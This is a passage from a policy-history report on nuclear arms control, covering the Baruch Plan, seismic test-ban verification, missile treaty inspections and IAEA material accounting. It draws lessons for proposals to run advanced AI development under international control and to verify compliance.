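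The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the change through Stalin's telegrams. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a call by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This was a real concession on inspection, but it kept the veto and did not provide for international ownership.

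At the end of December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing. Delegates were still meeting when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, and they stopped that November.

### Explanations for the failure

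One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan that denied him the bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin had expected Truman to keep the American bombs too. This is one official's recollection, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. Holloway adds that Stalin's careful editing of the Soviet proposals does not show that he wanted an agreement, since he also needed a respectable alternative to the American plan.

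Others blame the American terms. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about why Moscow rejected it. The vote showed that the United States could win ten votes out of twelve, so a Soviet leader might have seen an Authority that no veto could restrain as an American agency with the right to survey Soviet territory. Baruch also gained very little by fighting over the veto, because punishing a great power for building bombs would have required threatening war, whatever the voting rules were. Stalin might have rejected better terms too, but offering them would have tested whether he would.

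American leaders were not trying very hard to reach an agreement either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they did it in four. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientific advisers, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years.

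Secrecy helped keep Groves's mistake from being corrected. He was trying to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of world output. Because this effort was a state secret, he did not explain how much his forecast relied on it, so few people could object that the Soviets might find their own ore, as they did in Central Asia and eastern Europe. Spying did further damage, because after news of a Soviet spy ring broke early in 1946, the American public increasingly wanted the military to control atomic energy, and Truman went along.

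The consultants also misjudged the causes of mistrust. They thought it came mainly from the rivalry over uranium and reactors, which they hoped common ownership would end. But in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were also quarrelling over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe, and no Authority could settle those disputes. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, faults the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviets required.

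Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of its causes would probably not have saved the plan. They work mainly from published histories, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and they acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Their explanation of why the plan failed is therefore less certain than their account of how American officials behaved. They also warn that this is a single case, and they look for lessons in how people made decisions.

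The most encouraging of these lessons is that a government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon made it official policy to give up that monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the scientists who supported the plan. They also find that support was broad but shallow. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they could blame the Soviets if talks failed. Others changed their minds as relations with Moscow worsened. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

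### Proposals for a single AI project

Several proposals for AI revive the idea of common ownership. Hatz highlights Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), who explicitly revisit the consultants' plan. They concede that it would intrude deeply on national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that emerging technologies may require something on that scale.

The closest equivalent of the Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban anyone else from doing so. Members would share the benefits, and companies could still build narrower systems.

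Under MAGIC, as under the Authority, inspectors would not have to judge intentions, because any large training run outside the consortium would be illegal whatever its purpose. But an unauthorised training run would be harder to spot than an unauthorised uranium mine, because it could take place in a data centre that also does lawful work. To make violations as easy to spot as the consultants wanted, the consortium would probably have to own the largest data centres or the most advanced chips as well as the laboratory. Hausenloy and his co-authors leave aside whether governments would accept the ban, although the 1946 plan failed because governments did not agree to it.

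The consortium would also find it harder to guard against seizure. A government that took over one of the Authority's plants would have needed about a year to build an arsenal with it. But a government could use copied model weights as soon as it had enough chips, and the other members of the consortium might not notice the theft. Spreading plants among many countries would have made the Authority's members safer, whereas each extra copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from. If the consortium kept its only copy in one country, the other members would have to trust the host.

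Looser proposals are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments would pool money and computing power in a shared laboratory, which could do safety research and give smaller countries access to advanced AI. They would find this much easier to accept than MAGIC because nobody would have to stop their own AI work. For the same reason, it would not end the race between companies or between states.

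In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggested another model, Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 that owned a global system of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States held a majority at first. A similar AI project would let the leading country keep much of its control in the early years. This would address one obstacle of 1946, the leading country's reluctance to give up control. But rivals may stay out, as the Soviet Union did from Intelsat during the Cold War. It helped set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Hatz cites a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues, which also applies here, that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

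"Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, would keep AI development under national control but borrows part of the 1946 bargain. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. This would give outsiders a reason to join. Gromyko had little reason to accept the 1946 offer, because his government was already acquiring the technology whose benefits it was promised. The proposal also depends on members continuing to control the chip supply, and Groves's experience with uranium is a reason for caution about that.

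None of these plans settles who would have to give something up first. The problem may be less severe for AI than it was for the bomb, because the United States has no monopoly to surrender, and two countries with similar capabilities could move through the stages together. Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. But companies own most frontier AI, whereas the American government owned its atomic plants in 1946 and could offer them to the Authority. A government joining a single AI project would have to persuade the companies to take part, buy them out or shut down their research. The consultants did not work out how to compensate the owners of uranium mines, and the owners of AI companies would expect far more.

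The consultants worried about concentrating too much in the Authority, so they tried to leave every activity they considered safe to governments and private companies. They thought the Security Council might oversee the rest, much as Congress oversees federal agencies. Members of a successful AI project would find oversight harder, because the project alone would have the world's most capable AI.

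## Verifying treaties on nuclear tests and missiles

After the talks of 1946 failed, each government kept its own atomic industry, and rivals had to find ways of checking any limits they agreed. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had concluded that inspecting a whole national industry was hopeless. American and Soviet negotiators eventually made checking easier by limiting things that could be detected or counted, chiefly nuclear explosions and long-range missiles. A state can do some of this checking from outside a rival's borders, without permission, using its own satellites, seismometers and other remote instruments, which diplomats call national technical means. On-site inspection requires the host's consent, and the two governments argued about it for nearly thirty years.

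### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In July 1958 experts from eight countries met in Geneva to design a network that could detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and under water, where sound waves travel far and debris is hard to hide. But a bomb buried deep enough leaves its debris in the rock, so distant observers can detect only its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

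The experts accepted one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so some stations should first record a downward movement. But when signals were weak, background vibration from wind, waves and traffic often hid the first movement. Western experts also warned that a cheating host could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

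*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining over the size of the network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers. He expected them to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons and above, leaving 20 to 100 a year for inspectors to investigate. The conference recommended a network based on his plan.

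The experts had seismic records from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957. New American tests in October 1958 seemed to show that they had been too optimistic. In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet delegation that Penney's network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a good network could detect, but nobody had the data to show this until years later.

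Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation raised another difficulty, known as decoupling. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls, and the rock springs back instead of breaking. Latter calculated that this could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists admitted that the theory was sound, but their government asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. American researchers found decoupling hard to carry out. They planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion for $3.2 million, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction. In 1966 they instead used a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, and found that it made the signal about 70 times weaker.

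### Three inspections or seven

Because no network could identify every event, the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious ones. In 1960 they asked for about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. After the Cuban crisis they lowered this to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed American negotiators had told his diplomats that so few would be enough, and he felt cheated when Kennedy asked for more. Talks on automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil also stalled, with the Americans asking for seven and the Soviets offering three.

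Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers of inspections, three and seven, were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. A simple calculation supports him. By 1962 the Americans expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, which they then thought equal to about 20 kilotons. Suppose there are twelve, and inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one. If one of the twelve is a secret test, three visits have a 25 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 58 per cent chance. But weapon designers usually need a series of tests. If four of the twelve are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one is about 75 per cent with three visits and 99 per cent with seven. Either number would have made a programme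 of large tests very risky, though smaller tests could have been hidden among many more earthquakes.

The Soviets regarded every inspection as a chance to spy. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough US senators would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty that followed the Cuban crisis therefore left out underground tests. It had no verification provisions, and each side relied on its own instruments.

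Seismologists found a much better way of identifying explosions just too late for those talks. An earthquake sends strong, slow waves along the Earth's surface as well as waves through its interior, while an explosion produces only weak surface waves. In 1963 James Brune and his colleagues reported that most of the earthquakes they studied had surface waves five to ten times larger than any from explosions of comparable size. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the American government had wanted to in 1963. Poor seismology had been a real obstacle to a comprehensive ban in 1963, but removing it was not enough to secure one. The governments did not take up such a ban again for most of the next decade, and they and other states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over thirty years.

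### How a legal test could look like a violation

In 1974 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the secretary chose that figure because it would hardly affect the American weapons programme. The Senate did not ratify the treaty, but from 1976 both governments said they were observing it.

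Nobody could mistake a 150-kiloton explosion for an earthquake. The problem was now to measure its size. Seismologists first work out its magnitude, m, from the height of the waves that several stations record, allowing for their distance. Magnitude is logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times as high. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons, using a formula fitted to explosions whose yield they already know. Richards and Zavales give one published formula for the American test site in Nevada and another for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

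Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

By the second formula, a Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log 150, or 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit.

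The formulas differ because the upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, whereas the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. Test sites within the Soviet Union also needed different formulas. *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data* uses m = 4.25 + 0.75 log Y for the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, by which a 150-kiloton explosion would register only 5.9.

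American officials had known about this effect since the mid-1960s. When they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. But they didn't know the yield of any Soviet explosion, so they couldn't work out the right correction for Kazakhstan. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. In 1977 the air force's scientific advisers recommended a correction about half as large as the seismic evidence suggested, because they did not want to underestimate any Soviet test. The government's formula is secret, but going by the two published formulas, half the correction would still make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like about 265 kilotons.

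From the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) supports the accusation and criticises the Carter administration for avoiding a confrontation by adopting the correction, which brought readings of around 300 kilotons within the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blame the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology. The data support their explanation. With the best estimate of the correction, only a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, and by no more than ordinary measurement error would produce. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit.

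Officials also misdescribed that measurement error. They said seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons while appearing to comply. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of registering 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of registering 600 or more. A government planning to cheat could not know which way the error would go, and each further test would add to the risk of being caught.

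Analysts could also have reduced the error by measuring different kinds of seismic waves separately and combining the results. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, combining them gives a factor of K raised to the power 1/√Z. For example, combining three methods that each have a factor of two would give a factor of about 1.5.

### The joint experiments of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Technicians have to know exactly where the bomb is, because at around 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

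CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because the tester had to help set it up. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's defence department, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, since time spent on CORRTEX would hold off demands for a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine use his remark to argue that officials exaggerated the problems with verification because they wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a ban, but Gaffney opposed one, so Gaffney's account is hard to dismiss.

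Paine's organisation had already shown that the Soviets would admit foreign instruments. In 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Two years later the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, both teams brought their own equipment so they could compare methods.

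The results embarrassed the supporters of CORRTEX. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured it at 140, the planned yield. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated error, and American officials rightly said that the test complied. But they had been treating similar readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating. The White House nevertheless said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had demonstrated the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness".

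The experiments helped more by giving each side facts about the other's test site. American scientists brought back samples of Soviet rock, and the Soviets disclosed the yields of five earlier tests. "We have never seen Soviet yields before," one American said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*. Seismologists could now use explosions of known size to check the correction they had argued about since 1977. In early 1990 the Bush administration stopped referring to "likely" violations, though it still said past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. Negotiators agreed on new procedures, including on-site measurement and seismic stations in the host country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it took effect in December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, so American inspectors never used their new rights at a Soviet explosion.

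### The test-ban network and North Korea

In 1996 governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size anywhere. Its International Monitoring System is designed to have 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney proposed in 1958. Fifty send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and the other 120 supply it on request. Other instruments detect sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

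The NSF (1996), the US science agency that helped fund some of the stations, said the network was meant to detect events of magnitude 4.25 and above and locate each within an area of less than 1,000 square kilometres. Richards and Zavales, in a later revision of their paper, reported that the network achieved a lower threshold of about 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the Semipalatinsk formula holds for very small explosions, that corresponds to about 25 tons of TNT set off in hard rock with no attempt to muffle it.

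North Korea has provided the main test of the network in practice. It carried out six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017. The network detected all of them, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place when many of the stations were unfinished. Two weeks after the first explosion, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep through cracks in the rock. Radioactive xenon can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot do, but it does not always escape. The network found none after the second explosion, in 2009, and took nearly two months to detect any after the third, in 2013.

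Estimating the size of these tests is still difficult. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* compares xenon measurements from Russia with simulations of a North Korean test. A yield of five to eight kilotons fitted best, but the measurement errors allowed anything from one to ten. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* calculates that the last test, in September 2017, released about nine times as much seismic moment, a measure of the forces at the source, as the previous test a year earlier. The monitoring organisation gave the 2017 test a magnitude of about 6.1, which is about 160 kilotons by the Semipalatinsk formula and about 490 by the Nevada formula. Published estimates mostly range from around 100 to more than 250 kilotons, and they will remain rough until someone learns the true yield of at least one North Korean test.

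The network cannot prove that nobody is carrying out very small tests. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably breaking the ban with very low-yield explosions, but he published no evidence, and Russia denied it. An on-site inspection might help settle such a dispute, but no government can demand one until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force in 2026, but its members pay for the network anyway. Lassina Zerbo, who used to run the organisation, says in EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that his staff were operating it "as if we were into force".

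### Counting missiles

The first American-Soviet limits on missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that satellites could count, mainly concrete silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and neither had to let inspectors in. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and mobile missiles would be hard to count.

Verification became a problem in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit shorter-range missiles in Europe, which crews could drive around at night. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American weapons factories, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. In the second round of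 talks, they asked for continuous access to only one factory on each side. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first visited bases to check each side's declared numbers, then watched crews blow up, burn, crush or launch the missiles. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The treaty did not require the warheads to be destroyed, and crews removed them before destroying the missiles. Inspectors could make short-notice visits for another ten years to check that no missiles had reappeared.

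Inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk no longer made the banned SS-20, but it made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors measured large vehicles leaving the gate and could X-ray a small section of a missile inside its canister. The X-ray showed enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the rest of the design. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a rocket plant in Utah.

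All these inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States had no right to send inspectors. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each superpower to 6,000 warheads and to 1,600 missiles and bombers with the range to reach the other. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile instead of counting the actual warheads, and inspectors could check that a particular missile carried no more than its assigned number. By this count each side had more than 10,000 warheads in 1990 and fewer than 6,000 by the end of 2001. The United States cut up more than 350 B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph.

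New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the warheads actually on each missile. The two sides regularly exchanged lists of their missiles, identified by individual numbers, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered the warheads, exposed the front of the missile, and let the inspectors count the covered objects. If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector. The counting rule for bombers was simpler but less accurate, because each bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry many more.

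The inspectors stopped travelling in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to the war and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. It doubts that negotiators can adapt a system built for two superpowers to three.

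### Why such treaties are rare

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals who both stopped could save the money and keep the same balance of power. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom do so because each refuses inspections that would reassure the other but also show it what to attack. They think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

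They set this out in a model of one state that might arm and another that monitors it. A deal will hold only if the first state expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt at secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an attempt. S is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the reward stops if the attempt succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and the monitor notices. The right side is the expected gain.

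In an invented example where S is 5, G is 20, k is 0.5 and λ is 10 per cent, the monitor needs to notice at least 22 per cent of attempts. If the cheat can work twice as fast, so that λ is 20 per cent, and nothing else changes, the monitor needs to notice about 63 per cent. Weapons that a state can build quickly or disguise as civilian goods therefore require closer inspection.

Closer inspection may also reveal where the host keeps its other weapons or how well it defends them. Above some level of access, the monitor would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more access than that, no deal can work. The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

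Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which take years to build in open shipyards where spies can see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how little war material Britain had. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors who searched it thoroughly would have learned how to kill him. He obstructed them even after he had given up the weapons, and American officials took this as proof that he still had them.

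The missile treaties fit the argument well too. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk and the covers on New START's warheads let inspectors answer one question while almost everything else stayed hidden. Russia's withdrawal from inspections also fits. In February 2023 President Putin complained that the Americans wanted to visit Russian nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them with drones. His complaint may have been a pretext, since the United States already had satellite pictures of the bases, but it matches the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe.

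The history of nuclear testing fits the model less well. Seismometers in other countries can detect a test without revealing much else about the state that carried it out, and by the late 1960s they were good enough to verify the comprehensive ban that Kennedy had wanted. But a treaty banning all tests was not completed until 1996, and it has not entered into force. In the model, a state is willing to give up arming for a suitable reward, but Reagan's officials wanted to keep testing new weapons whatever the Soviets did. Panda and James McKeon also consider the main obstacles to nuclear verification political.

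Others think such obstacles arise before verification becomes an issue. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and so do not share the American interest in stability. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides must be willing to bargain before anyone can usefully design inspections. The success of the second round of INF talks could be explained by either verification or political will. Coe and Vaynman credit safer inspections, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, and a leader who wants an agreement may worry less about the risks of inspection. Their argument explains which weapons governments agree to limit, and how they check compliance, better than it explains when governments want an agreement at all.

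It also suggests ways to make inspection safer. Better satellites reduce the need for visits. But Daley, who applies the argument to AI data centres, warns that better analysis also helps a monitor extract secrets from whatever it can see. Another way is to have a neutral body inspect and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides then have to trust that body to report violations and keep everything else secret. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a body, but the CIA reportedly placed its own people among them and used the inspections to coordinate with plotters against Saddam.

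## Accounting for nuclear material: how IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the longest-running attempt at a neutral inspectorate. The NPT later required every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections. This is close to the arrangement that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants rejected in 1946. It has worked better than they expected at declared plants, but the agency's worst failures have involved plants and material that governments hid.

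Panda and McKeon say that people writing about AI often confuse safeguards with arms control. In arms control, rivals check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated, whereas under safeguards an international body checks that a country's civilian nuclear industry really is civilian. The five nuclear powers in the NPT choose which of their plants to open to the IAEA. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials.

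### How much material, and how soon

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material early enough for other governments to respond. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

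How soon the agency needs to notice depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
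| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Neither standard is especially strict. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and experienced designers can use less. A state that had already built and tested every other part could finish the metal parts within the month the agency allows itself. Few states could prepare so thoroughly in secret, but the standards offer the least protection against one that did.

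### Declaring, measuring and sealing

Safeguards begin when a government declares the design of each nuclear plant to the agency. The government then sends regular accounts of the nuclear material the plant holds, receives and ships out. Under the original rules, a government could wait to send the design until 180 days before nuclear material reached a new plant. The agency now asks for it as soon as the government decides to build, so that inspectors can check the plant against the design during construction.

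Inspectors check the plant's records against the government's reports, then check the material. At most power stations they can count fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, they have to weigh containers, measure the radiation coming from them and send samples to a laboratory. A cheat could falsify the records, replace missing fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors can make borrowing harder by visiting several plants at once.

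Inspectors rarely need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. Someone would have to empty four of them to get a significant quantity. If inspectors pick 32 containers at random and always recognise an empty one, they have about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If they pick 88, the chance is about 90 per cent.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Inspectors photograph the random scratches inside a metal seal before attaching it, and later compare the scratches with the photograph to make sure nobody has substituted a copy. Cameras record any movement of fuel or equipment. While the seals are unbroken and the recordings complete, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The agency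 calls this "continuity of knowledge".

### The material balance

At least once a year, a plant's operator measures everything on the site and closes the accounts. The key figure is the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships out 7,900 and ends with 590, then 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. At a store of sealed fuel assemblies, a nonzero figure means someone has made a mistake or taken something. At a plant that handles liquids or powders, the figure is almost never zero, and can be negative, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters.

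These errors matter most at a large reprocessing plant. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The agency expects an error of about 1 per cent in the material balance of such a plant, which at Rokkasho would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

That 80 kilograms is a standard deviation, so an honest operator's figure would fall within 80 kilograms of zero in about two years out of three. To keep the chance of a false alarm to no more than 5 per cent a year, the inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms. If someone stole 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 to 6 per cent. A thief would have to take about 263 kilograms to face a 95 per cent chance of detection, and that is enough for more than thirty bombs by the agency's own standard.

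Closing the accounts every month would help detect a sudden theft. About 667 kilograms would pass through in a month, with an error of nearly 7 kilograms, and a loss of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about a third of the time. But a thief could instead take two-thirds of a kilogram each month. Inspectors could look for this by adding up the monthly figures. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel out, leaving an error of about 23 kilograms over the year. But if a badly calibrated instrument caused the same error every month, the error over the year would again be 80 kilograms.

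Inspectors therefore monitor the ways out of the plant as well as checking its accounts. Used fuel is so radioactive that the machinery stands behind thick concrete, with few openings through which anyone could remove plutonium. The agency puts cameras and radiation detectors at these openings. Instruments in the tanks record the level and density of the liquid, so inspectors can investigate an unexplained drop. During construction, inspectors look for pipes that aren't on the drawings, and when a large plant is running, they may stay on site continuously. These measures make it harder to remove plutonium unseen, though they do little to make the annual balance more accurate.

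A plant can lose track of plutonium without any being stolen. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its older plant at Tokai had come up 206 kilograms short over 25 years, out of about 7 tonnes. It later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, after better estimates of radioactive decay and of plutonium in waste, and nobody found evidence of theft. In 2005, staff at Sellafield in England discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium. Containment had worked better than accounting there, because the plutonium stayed inside a sealed, steel-lined room during the months it took staff to notice the leak.

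### What follows a finding

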